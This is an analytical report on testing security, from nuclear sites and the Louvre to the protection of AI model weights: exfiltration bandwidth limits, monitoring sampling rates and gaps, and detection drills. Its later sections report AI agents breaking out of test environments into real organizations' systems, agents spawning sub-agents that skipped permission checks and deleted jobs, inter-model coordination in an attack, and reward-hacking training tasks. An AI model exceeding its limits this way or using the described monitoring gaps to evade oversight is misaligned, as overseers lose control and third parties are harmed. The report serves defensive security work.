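The museum's risk map, which the board approved every year, gave intrusion a score of 8 out of 64, in the low-risk green zone. The museum had lowered that score from 12 between 2022 and 2023, although the glass was as weak as before. La Tribune de l'Art's *Lies from the Louvre about security* quotes the audit court as saying that only three of the map's 58 risks counted as critical, all in computer security. In 2024 only 3 percent of the reception and surveillance staff had training in theft and intrusion.

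The Louvre began work on a master plan for security equipment in 2017 and expected to finish in 2033. In 2022 a new management judged the plan too modest and added cameras around the whole perimeter and modern control rooms to it. Given the later break-in, these were the right priorities, but rewriting the plan delayed the work. Boursorama's *La sûreté au Louvre a été négligée, déplore la commission d'enquête parlementaire* (2026) reports that the parliamentary inquiry put the delay at 20 to 27 months, and that its rapporteur, Alexis Corbière, said the lost time might have made a difference.

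The Assemblée nationale heard that the Louvre had spent a little over €90 million on security between 2016 and 2025, but only about €3 million of it under the master plan. Most of the rest paid for gates around the grounds and private guards outside. The inspectors approved of having a comprehensive plan but argued that it should not have delayed urgent work such as outdoor cameras. Laurence des Cars, the museum's president at the time, called the charge that she had put lavish spending ahead of protection "absolutely false". Corbin thought managers had not acted in bad faith but had underestimated the risk and therefore did not treat it as urgent.

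Des Cars told the Assemblée nationale in November 2025 that the museum would take more than twenty emergency measures, including appointing a security coordinator who would report to the president. She left in February 2026. A year after the theft, major gaps remained despite a budget of €330 million, according to Blick's *Un an après le casse du siècle, le Louvre très vulnérable* (2026). The French government has presented a national plan that includes moving the most sensitive works to safer places, according to RTL's *Œuvres déplacées, copies exposées, intelligence artificielle* (2026).

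### Sabotage at Doel 4

The intruders at Y-12 and the Louvre came from outside, but an insider probably sabotaged Doel 4, a nuclear reactor near Antwerp in Belgium. In August 2014 someone drained the lubricating oil from the reactor's steam turbine. The turbine ran without oil and suffered heavy damage, and the reactor shut down automatically. The turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and no radiation escaped, but the reactor stayed out of service for more than four months. Investigators treated the act as sabotage but have not publicly identified the culprit.

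Fences, perimeter cameras and a fast guard force offer little protection against someone with permission to be in the building. The controls that matter are limits on who can enter an area alone, cameras on vital equipment, and a second person for sensitive tasks. Records of who was where can't prevent sabotage, but they may deter an insider who expects them to lead to an arrest. At Doel, investigators evidently could not name anyone from such records. A site can test its records without touching its machinery by having an evaluator pick a piece of equipment and an hour of the previous week, then ask the security staff to establish from the records who was near it.

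Because the case is unsolved, outsiders know much less about which controls failed at Doel than at Y-12. If the saboteur had a legitimate reason to be there, the weakness was letting one person act alone. If not, the access controls also failed.

### Hindsight and the sites that nobody attacked

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The dead camera at Y-12 stood out after the break-in, but it had been one entry on a long list. Investigators also know which questions to ask. An evaluator who visited the Louvre in September 2025, the month before the burglary there, might have worried about fire, a cyberattack or a visitor with a knife instead.

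Findings that predate the event are less open to this objection. The 2010 reports on Y-12 and the 2017 and 2018 audits of the Louvre described the weaknesses before anyone knew there would be a break-in. The French audit court (Cour des comptes) published *L'établissement public du musée du Louvre* (2025) in November 2025, but its auditors had done their work before the theft, according to the Lethbridge Herald's *The Louvre urged to speed up security upgrades* (2025).

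Still, old warnings are weaker evidence than they seem, because audits nearly always find something wrong. Suppose that 60 of 100 similar sites have a serious warning on file, and that the warnings are unrelated to which site is broken into. The next site broken into will have a 60 percent chance of having a warning on file, and if there is one, journalists will find it. To learn whether warnings predict break-ins, researchers would need to know how common warnings are at sites that have not had a break-in.

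*La protection du patrimoine national et la sécurisation des musées* (Portier and Corbière, 2026) cites a ministry survey in which 616 French museums answered questions about their security in 2024. Only 54 percent had video surveillance, and 23 percent had an emergency and risk prevention plan. Weak security is therefore common, but the inquiry names only four other French museums that suffered thefts between November 2024 and October 2025. The published figures do not show whether museums without cameras or plans suffered more thefts than the others.

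Y-12 allows a better comparison because a department-led review after the break-in also examined other sites with weapons-usable material. According to GAO, the review concluded that the conditions behind the break-in were concentrated at Y-12. This supports the view that slow repairs and tolerated outages mattered, since they were not simply normal for such sites. But the review appeared almost a year after the break-in, when every site had had reason to fix its problems, and a judgment that a site would stop such an intrusion is weaker evidence than a test. A separate task force found that Y-12's troubles were part of a wider pattern in how NNSA managed security. Both conclusions can be right if the agency's oversight was weak everywhere but only Y-12 had let its equipment decline so far.

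Real break-ins are also a biased sample, because thieves look for weak targets. Museums that have been robbed are probably less secure than average. The Y-12 activists did not expect to get past the first security fence, so their success was closer to a random test of the site, although it was only one test.

Five separate failures occurred during the Y-12 intrusion. A camera was not working, an officer missed the intruders on a screen, another silenced an alarm, guards misjudged the hammering, and nobody sent an officer promptly. If each failure had an independent 10 percent chance of occurring, all five would occur together in one out of 100,000 intrusions. It is much more likely that such failures were common at Y-12 or had shared causes, such as frequent nuisance alarms and poor maintenance. Both explanations suggest that a few covert tests would have revealed problems.

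A stronger study would match each attacked site with several similar ones and give evaluators every site's records from before the attack, without telling them which site was attacked. Security records are usually secret, so only governments could do this. Until such a study exists, break-ins are best used to suggest what to test at other sites. The right test is easy to name after a break-in, but most of the tests below are cheap enough to run at sites that haven't had one.

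| Failure | Case | Test that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment passes its routine test although one function is dead | Y-12 | A staged intrusion that exercises every function of the device |
| An operator has the intruder on screen and does not notice | Y-12 | Recorded intrusions inserted among ordinary alarms |
| A guard silences an alarm without assessing it | Y-12 | A covert alarm test, timed until someone establishes the cause |
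| Guards take intruders for workers | Y-12 | An unannounced check of whether guards know who is due to work that night |
| Several tolerated faults weaken the same area | Y-12 | A path calculation repeated with each day's list of outages |
| A compensatory measure becomes permanent and is too slow | Y-12 | A timed trial of the substitute, and a review of how long each one has been in place |
| Good ratings rest on the contractor's own reports | Y-12 | An outsider's repeat of a random sample of the contractor's tests |
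| An upgrade increases false and nuisance alarms | Y-12 | An alarm count with the old sensors connected, before the switch |
| A camera records the attack but nobody is watching | Louvre | Staged suspicious activity outside, timed until an operator reports it |
| A barrier holds for only seconds | Louvre | A laboratory test of the same glass, compared with the response time |
| Responders go to the wrong place | Louvre | A joint exercise with the police, from the first alarm to arrival at the right spot |
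| Audit findings disappear when managers change | Louvre | A request to the current managers to list all open findings and their status |
| An insider can act alone and stay unidentified | Doel 4 | An attempt to establish from the records who was near a given machine at a given hour |

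## Testing the protection of AI model weights

A building that holds model weights has doors, guards and an alarm station, so many of the tests that would have exposed the failures at Y-12 and the Louvre would work there too. But someone can copy weights without removing anything or coming near the building, and the developer cannot recover the copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research institute RAND, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. A copy is attractive because running a model costs far less than training one. The report cites a reported $78 million to train GPT-4 and an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words) to run such a model.

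Weights are also harder to lock away, because a model is useful only while it is running. RAND considers five settings in which a developer has to protect them: training, research, the company's own use, public access over the internet, and copies that run on another organization's premises. In each setting, staff and programs have good reasons to use the weights, so an alarm triggered by every use would sound constantly. But most of these uses don't require anyone to read the whole file, so a developer can require people to use software that runs the model without giving them a copy.

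The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so copying them without authorization is easier to notice or prevent than stealing a short document.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND consulted 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could use each one. It then defined five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
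|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Individual criminals, hacker groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-backed groups able to run more than 100 such operations a year |
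| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | An operation tailored to one company, with very large resources |

Each security level (SL) includes the measures of the levels below it and adds more demanding tests. SL1 requires only internal reviews, while SL2 adds outside reviews and drills to find employees who ignore the rules. SL3 adds physical penetration tests, in which testers try to get into the developer's buildings, and an elite outside red team that knows the system's design and code. It also calls for honeypots, decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. At SL4, hardware protects the monitoring logs and limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored.

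The levels combine the two kinds of evaluation used at nuclear sites. Each level has a performance-based definition, the attackers that the system should stop, and a prescriptive list of measures. A company that has put every SL3 measure in place has not yet shown that it would stop a criminal syndicate. RAND describes the lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

### A draft standard for the highest level

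The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that includes security staff from AI companies, has made the most detailed public attempt to specify SL5. It published the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March. The draft's threat model is an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

The draft puts the weights in isolated parts of the network called weight enclaves. Each enclave has to fit inside a single facility, runs only approved and signed software, and belongs to a larger network with no connection to the outside world. A physical limit caps how much data can leave the enclave per second. Anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

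The rules for the building come largely from US standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Every entrance has a pair of interlocking doors, and sensors cover the entry points and the space inside. Two authorized people must be present at all times, and two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights. Responders have five minutes to answer an alarm if the protected material is in open storage, and 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. Because a running server can't be kept in a safe, the five-minute limit would probably apply to most weight enclaves.

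The draft contains much less about checking that all this works. It builds on ten families of security controls from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalog, but leaves out the families for assessment, audit logging and incident response. They are missing because the first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and most other controls are expected to come from existing high-security standards. The June 4 update of SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is still version 0.1 and has the same ten families. For incident response, developers can meanwhile use an industry framework announced in OASIS's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025).

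The draft does require a few tests. Developers must test whether data can get out of the enclave, but they choose how often. SL5 Task Force's *Prevent Exfiltration*, the updated text of that control, still sets no frequency. Developers must also check a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, for example by confirming that the chips reject unsigned software. As with door alarms, a sample can easily miss rare faults. If someone has tampered with ten chips in a delivery of 10,000, a random sample of 59 will miss all ten about 94 percent of the time.

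### Delay measured in transfer time

For a theft over a network, the bandwidth limit does the work of walls and locks. The time it takes to copy a file is the file's size divided by the speed of the connection. Two terabytes, an illustrative size for a large model, are 16 trillion bits. The last column of the table shows how much of the file a thief would have after three and a half hours:

| Outbound limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Copied after 3.5 hours |
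|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | All of it |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 79% |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 8% |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 0.8% |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 0.008% |

Detection and response together have to take less time than the transfer. Suppose that software raises an alarm after half an hour, an analyst needs two hours to establish that the transfer is unauthorized, and it takes another hour to reach someone who can cut the connection. At 1 gigabit per second, the developer stops the copy with 57 minutes to spare. If the last step takes two hours, perhaps because it is the weekend, the thief finishes about three minutes before the connection is cut. At 10 megabits per second, even the slower response would stop the copy with more than 18 days to spare.

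The critical detection point from path analysis therefore becomes a deadline for detection. If assessment and response take three hours, the alarm has to come within the first hour and a half of a transfer at 1 gigabit per second, but can come on the 18th day at 10 megabits per second.

These times depend on the file size and connection speed used to calculate them. The file size should be that of the smallest copy still useful to a thief, which may be smaller than the copy the developer normally runs. The speed should be the total across all exits, so ten connections limited to 10 megabits per second each would let a thief take a copy in less than two days. A thief can also stop and resume, so a developer that counts outbound data only within each session could miss a theft spread over months. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues include bandwidth accounting among the measures that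 should back up the limit.

They also describe the limit as a hard cap that prevents theft even if nobody detects the attempt, but this is true only of a very low limit. A connection limited to 10 megabits per second can carry almost 20 copies of a 2-terabyte file in a year, so a developer with that limit still depends on monitoring. At 100 kilobits per second, the limit alone would protect the file for five years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. The draft leaves the choice of limit open, and so does the updated list in the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions*.

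A low limit also restricts what the model can do for its users. At about six bytes per word, 100 kilobits per second carries roughly 2,000 words of plain text a second, which is enough for a research team but not for millions of customers. The draft suggests saving bandwidth by sending out only final answers and keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave. But *Security*, a conference talk by the Task Force's leader (Thiergart, 2025), listed as an open research question whether a developer could keep running models for users at SL5.

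Blocking all hidden traffic may not be worth the cost. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* addresses a different problem, monitoring a data center whose owner might cheat. After three weeks of research, its author estimates that defenses become much cheaper if they can tolerate a few kilobits per second of hidden traffic. At 5 kilobits per second, copying 2 terabytes would take about a century.

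Bandwidth limits don't stop an intruder from physically carrying out a drive. An intruder who gets into the room may need only minutes, and the delay again comes from doors and walls. The draft gives responders a five-minute limit but doesn't set how long barriers must delay an intruder. If an intruder needs four minutes after the first alarm to take a drive and get out, guards can meet their limit and still arrive a minute too late. Encryption helps because a stolen drive is useless without the key, but the developer then has to test the protection of the keys as carefully as that of the drives.

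Some secrets are too small for these measures to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that the methods behind a model can leak in a few lines of code or a brief conversation. RAND also lists distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's answers, as a way to steal a model's abilities. A test of file transfers would not reveal this theft because the data leaves as ordinary answers.

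### A test program

The draft does not include a test program, but the methods used at nuclear sites can supply most of one. The frequencies below are illustrative:

| Test | What counts as a pass | How often | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat check of every log source | Staff learn within minutes that a source has gone silent | Continuously | A source that is alive but fails to record important events |
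| Attempt to exceed the bandwidth limit | The measured speed stays below the limit | Weekly and after every change | Exits that nobody has listed |
| Harmless planted transfer | An analyst identifies it in time to cut it off | Daily for the software, several a month for analysts | Transfers of other kinds |
| Timed guard response | Guards reach the right door within the limit | Monthly, at varied hours | Whether the guards could stop an attacker |
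| Unannounced entry test | Staff or doors stop the tester, and someone reports it | A few times a year | Insiders who are allowed to be there |
| Cutoff drill | Every session of a test account ends and the connection goes dead | Monthly | Accounts and connections missing from the list |
| Joint exercise with landlord and cloud provider | All three act correctly on the same alarm | Once or twice a year | How alert people are on an ordinary day |

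The developer needs a complete list of where the weights are stored before running any of these tests. RAND lists forgotten, less secure copies among the ways thieves get around a strong defense. Passing every test at the main enclave does not show that the weights are protected if a researcher has left another copy on an ordinary server.

#### Logs that go silent

A heartbeat is a short message that a log source, such as a server or a door controller, sends at fixed intervals to show that it is working. If a large developer has 2,000 sources and each is down 0.1 percent of the time, an average of two are silent at any moment, and the developer needs to know which ones they are.

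The time needed to transfer the weights limits how long staff can wait between checks. If they check a monitoring source once a week, a random failure will go unnoticed for three and a half days on average. That leaves ample time to detect an 18.5-day transfer before it finishes, but a thief with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection could copy the weights many times over before anyone noticed the failure.

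A heartbeat shows only that a source can send messages, so testers should also create a known event, such as a test account opening a dummy file, and check that it appears in the log with the right name and time. They should also compare the list of log sources with the list of machines, because nobody will notice a missing heartbeat from a new server that has never sent one.

#### Planted transfers

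To test the monitoring, testers can send out a file of random numbers that resembles model weights in size and format but is worthless to a thief. If the software raises an alarm for all 59 of 59 such transfers, testers can be 95 percent confident that it detects at least 95 percent of them, by the same calculation used for fence sensors. This result holds only for transfers of the kind tested, so a developer that wants the same evidence for four routes at three speeds each needs 12 sets of 59, or 708 transfers.

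Unlike a fence sensor, software usually produces the same result for the same input, so sending one file 59 times over one route is little more than a single trial. The testers have to vary the time, the sending machine, the account and the file. They should also avoid giving the test files a common mark that the software or the analysts could learn to recognize, as airport screeners can recognize flawed artificial images.

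An alarm counts as detection only once an analyst has assessed it correctly. Automated transfers can test the software every day, but an analyst who spent 20 minutes on each of the 708 transfers would need 236 hours. It therefore makes sense to send analysts only some of the alarms, without telling them which are tests. If the software catches 59 out of 59 test transfers and analysts then judge 29 out of 29 alarms correctly, the developer can claim with at least 90 percent confidence that the detection probability is at least 0.85 (0.95 for the software × 0.90 for the analysts).

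Some of the planted transfers should come from accounts used by programs, because monitoring based only on the working habits of human engineers may respond poorly to a program that moves data at all hours. Thiergart argues that developers must treat AI systems as a new type of insider threat. The draft standard covers models that might try to copy themselves out, but does not yet include measures specific to them.

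#### Guards and entrances

Tests of guards should report the spread of response times as well as the average. A guard force that averages four minutes, with a standard deviation of one minute, will exceed the five-minute limit about one time in six. The tests should include nights, weekends and shift changes, and timing should stop only when guards reach the right door.

Unannounced entry tests need the same authorization and safety controls as other covert tests. At a site that follows the draft, testers could check whether the doors admit two people on one badge and whether anyone objects when a visitor's escort walks away. They could also check what happens when one of the two people in the room leaves, because a two-person rule provides little protection if no system or person detects that only one remains.

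#### Cutting someone off

In a cutoff drill, staff receive a report that an account is stealing weights and must cut off its access. The account belongs to the testers, who keep trying to use it and record when their last session ends. That time often matters more than the time an administrator disabled the account, because a program that has already logged in may keep working. The drill should also cover the keys that the account's programs use, and at least some drills should take place in the middle of the night.

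Staff also have to practice cutting a real connection, starting with one that nobody needs at the time. A written procedure may fail because the only person with the right password is on a plane, or because the order to disconnect is sent over the connection that staff are about to cut. The draft refers to detection and response controls from the NIST catalog, but does not set a time for cutting off access.

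#### The landlord and the cloud provider

When a developer rents its data center, the landlord may employ the guards and control the doors, while a cloud provider may run the machines and keep some of the logs. When duties are split this way, as they were at Y-12, each company can pass its own tests even if an alarm never gets from one company to another.

A joint exercise could start with an event that only one of the companies involved can see. For example, a guard employed by the landlord could find an open server cabinet at 3 a.m. The organizers would then record how long the developer takes to learn which machines are inside, whether they hold weights, and who will disconnect them. In another exercise, the cloud provider could notice unusual traffic and have to find the right person at the developer. A call to a general support line could waste time, as the Louvre's incomplete call to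 the police did. The contracts have to allow such exercises, so before signing, a developer should ask for the right to run them.

### No agreed attacker

A nuclear operator gets its design basis threat from the state. An AI developer can use RAND's security levels to describe an attacker, but the draft lets each organization decide which of its models need SL5 protection. The draft's building rules also depend on whether the developer is worried only about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage.

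RAND found that experts agree much more about what amateurs and criminals can do than about the abilities of leading states, the attackers who matter most at the higher security levels. It warned that the known cases probably understate those abilities, because most advanced intruders remain undiscovered for years. A developer can therefore have good evidence that it would catch the transfers it planted while knowing very little about how a state would steal the weights.

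*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's study, proposes that US intelligence and military agencies attack strategically important AI systems every quarter. They would use methods unavailable to commercial testers, including undisclosed software flaws and insiders' credentials. These exercises would simulate the attacker in the draft much more closely. But like force-on-force exercises, they would be too infrequent to measure a success rate, since 29 successful defenses in a row would take more than seven years.

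Few systems would stay the same for that long. A fence sensor may work unchanged for a decade, but developers constantly add machines, replace software and reorganize networks, and any of these changes can make last month's result obsolete. Weight enclaves should be easier to test than the rest of the company because they run only approved software. Each time new software is approved, testers could run a short set of planted transfers before it handles real weights.

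### When to disconnect

The faster a thief can copy the weights, the less time an analyst has to find out whether an alarm is real. At 10 gigabits per second, the only safe response may be to disconnect automatically and investigate afterwards. But if one false or nuisance alarm a week shuts the system down for two hours, the developer loses more than four days of operating time a year. Managers would be under pressure to make the alarm less sensitive or turn off the automatic response, and either change could leave the developer less protected than the system's design suggests.

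A lower bandwidth limit eases this problem. If copying the weights takes 18.5 days, an analyst can spend a day investigating a doubtful alarm, and the developer will rarely disconnect systems over a false one. Smaller responses, such as suspending one account or slowing one connection, also help. The developer should include them in its drills, because staff who have practiced only a complete shutdown may hesitate to act.

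Two-person rules should not slow the response. In its text on dual authorization, NIST tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when safety depends on an immediate response. The same reasoning suggests letting one person cut a connection to the weights but requiring two people to restore it.

### Whether a private company can reach SL5

Nevo believes no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier AI system and defend it against the most capable states. He argues that companies bear only part of the harm from a theft and that competition discourages any one of them from spending heavily on security. He thinks the US government should own the most secure data centers and run them with private partners, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

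The Task Force is trying to preserve the option for AI companies to reach SL5 without the government's help. It wants them to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. But Thiergart and colleagues concede that private background checks are inherently limited, and they leave open whether companies can reach SL5 on their own. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may also restrict how closely a company can monitor its staff.

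Government methods do not transfer easily to AI companies either. According to Thiergart's talk, US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, many of its technical staff are not US citizens, and dividing information as strictly as secret government programs do would reduce productivity too much. Government ownership also does not guarantee good security, as Y-12 showed. Public agencies are probably better than private companies at vetting staff and imitating foreign intelligence services. But a private company can check its logs, stage transfers to test whether they are detected, and time its guards' response without government help.

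Someone outside the company needs to check the test results. The draft would have a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify its facilities, but it also raises the question of whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Experience at nuclear sites suggests it would provide little. An outside team could repeat a random sample of the company's planted transfers and guard drills without access to the weights.

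## What is known about monitoring and response at AI developers

Public evidence about monitoring and response at AI developers comes mostly from the developers' own reports, incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into other organizations' computers, a criminal case involving Google, and a few outside reviewers. The public can't measure how quickly a developer's guards respond or read its security logs. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task on a computer in many steps, often for hours, without a person directing each step. Much of the evidence concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

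### Controls and test results

A developer's statement about security can describe a control, such as a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It can also report a test of that control, which would include how often testers tried to get access with only one approval and what happened.

In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of planned security controls and said that many were already in place. The list included central storage of security logs, automated detection of access to critical assets, decoys that look like model weights, simulated insider attacks and tests of physical security. RAND recommends several of these measures. But because the list describes plans, it doesn't show how often testers got past the controls or how soon anyone noticed them.

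An appendix to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's internal monitoring and its limits. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), counts ten controls that protect the model weights, including limits on outbound bandwidth, two-party approval for access, and central monitoring for unusual activity. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but removed the caveats from the public version, which doesn't identify the six controls. Removing them is reasonable because they could help a thief, but outsiders cannot judge how serious the limitations are without them.

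The controls are meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. According to the commentary, the report excludes sophisticated insiders and states with previously unknown attack methods from the controls' scope, and says that no frontier developer can currently stop them. This scope is roughly RAND's SL3 without the most capable insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusion for insiders, which had covered only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. A nuclear operator could not make such a change itself, because the state writes its design basis threat.

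Anthropic has since raised its standards for training its next models. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company delayed the start of training from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to protect the weights better. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Like the count of 750,000 prohibited items that guards found at US federal buildings, this figure doesn't show how many were missed.

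Published tests mostly concern the software that monitors AI agents. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both use synthetic attacks, which are constructed records of an agent doing something harmful, to check whether an AI monitor flags them. Like a planted transfer, a synthetic attack tests only detection unless the people who review flagged records must also judge it without knowing it is a test.

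### How much of the activity anyone checks

Anthropic's monitors read records of what its models did inside the company, usually after the fact. The blogger's commentary gives these rates for the period before the August report:

| Internal activity | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | The output | All |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and tool use | The output | 5% |
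| Consequential actions by common coding agents | The request and the output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with tool use | The request and the output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | The request and the output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Tool use means the model acts through other software, for example by running a program. According to the commentary, the breaches described below occurred in the category with a rate of 0.2 percent.

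The chance of detection at such a rate depends on how long the suspicious activity lasts. Suppose the monitor picks individual exchanges at random, and an agent's run contains 50 that it would flag if it read them. At a rate of 0.2 percent, the chance that it reads at least one of them is about 10 percent. With 500 such exchanges, the chance rises to 63 percent. At a rate of 25 percent, it would almost certainly read at least one even if there were only 50. Low sampling rates can therefore catch long or repeated misbehavior but will usually miss a short theft. They also work poorly when no single exchange looks suspicious. Anthropic has caught several attacks through customers' accounts only by comparing many requests over time, which is one reason it wants to keep records from its most capable models for 30 days.

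A second stage of software removes false positives and passes about 50 cases a week to human reviewers, or 2,600 a year. If one of those 2,600 were a serious incident, such incidents would be far rarer than the targets in any of the baggage experiments. Adding one synthetic case a week would raise the share of cases that are real or simulated incidents to about 2 percent. After 29 weeks without a miss, Anthropic could claim with 95 percent confidence that its reviewers recognize at least 90 percent of such cases.

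There is some evidence that human reviewers at Anthropic dismiss correct warnings. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's software flagged faulty training tasks, including some that rewarded models for cheating, but that reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. These faults were not intrusions, but as at Y-12, the failure was in assessing the warnings rather than in detecting the problem.

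By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the company said in an October filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its monitoring still did not cover every deployment and might miss subtle misbehavior. A company about to sell shares has good reason to mention every possible risk, so the filing confirms that coverage is incomplete but does not show how large the gap is.

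### Gaps that nobody was watching

The August report describes an incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Neither logging nor the automated monitoring covered this employee's use of AI. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that ran without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other computing jobs.

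Anthropic discovered these agents because of the missing jobs. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because no monitoring record exists. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. If an agent or a person had copied weights in the same unmonitored area instead of deleting jobs, they might have left no noticeable trace.

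The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another gap, from May 2025 to April 2026. During those eleven months, filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons were not running for roughly 50,000 contractors who rate the models' answers. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that Anthropic later reviewed stored conversations and found no concerning misuse. A daily test message that the filters should block would have exposed the fault within a day.

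In April 2026, contractors at outside firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks, until Anthropic learned of the access and ended it within 90 minutes. The contractors did not gain access to any model weights, but the case shows how little a fast response helps when detection is slow. A check that revealed the misuse after one day would have shortened the access by almost two weeks, compared with 45 minutes from halving the response time.

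### How long the breaches of 2026 went unnoticed

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests or other tasks, going beyond the limits people had meant to set. Nobody stole model weights, but the incidents show how long developers took to notice that something had gone wrong.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations.

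The models were doing hacking exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the exercises. In the case with the most serious impact, a model obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

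The table compares these incidents with others from the same year:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer or tester knew | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August, about seven months later | Anthropic, while preparing records for outside investigators |
| Three more breaches by Claude models | From April | July 24, up to about three months later | Anthropic, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
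| OpenAI's agents at an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | August, six to eleven weeks later | Apparently OpenAI, which told the government on September 10 |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20, seven to nine days later | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on July 16 |
| Actions on the live internet in tests by the UK AI Security Institute | July 25–28 | By August 4, at most ten days later | The institute, which was running the tests |

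Anthropic acted quickly once it began searching for breaches, but the evidence had been in its own records for up to three months. The Louvre had similarly recorded its thieves while nobody was watching the footage. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the first day of the search, identified the three breaches on the second and notified the affected organizations three days after that. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

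In a letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, argued that nothing in the company's answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. Anthropic did find them through its own search, without a complaint from a victim, but it started looking only because another company had disclosed a similar failure. The evidence therefore supports Casar's criticism of the routine monitoring. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. It watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but its software generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

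OpenAI seems to have had an earlier warning. According to its own report, cited in Casar's letter, a team there had seen unauthorized communication between the models in late May, but its significance was not passed up the chain. If so, the seven to nine days in the table understate the delay, because the team had seen part of the problem about six weeks before the attack. By July the scale was hard to overlook. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

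The fastest response came from PyPI, a public library of programs, which did not know that an AI developer was involved. In one of Anthropic's breaches, a model uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, whose automated security systems removed it after about an hour. By then 15 computers had run the package, and the model used passwords from one of them to get into a security company's systems. Without the removal, the package might have stayed online for weeks.

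Anthropic's affected tests ran on separate computers with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, so the breaches reveal little about whether a thief could reach the weights. They are better evidence about latent faults: a connection that should have been closed stayed open for months because neither Anthropic nor its partner tested it. A simple test would have been to try to reach an outside address before each exercise and confirm that the attempt failed. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify before every evaluation that such attempts fail.

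### Searching 481 million records

Anthropic's first search, in July, also missed a breach. It left out the set of records containing the January breach, which the company found in August while assembling material for METR and disclosed in September. The search tool couldn't detect a breach in records it wasn't given, just as a heartbeat check can't show that a server has gone silent if the server isn't on its list.

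The company then searched about 481 million records in two stages. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 percent, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the flagged records. The search found all four known breaches again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding four out of four is a small test of the search. If the four were a random sample of such breaches, Anthropic could be 95 percent confident only that the search finds at least 47 percent of them. The evidence is weaker still if the search's designers had the four known cases in mind, because the search would then be more likely to find those cases than unknown ones.

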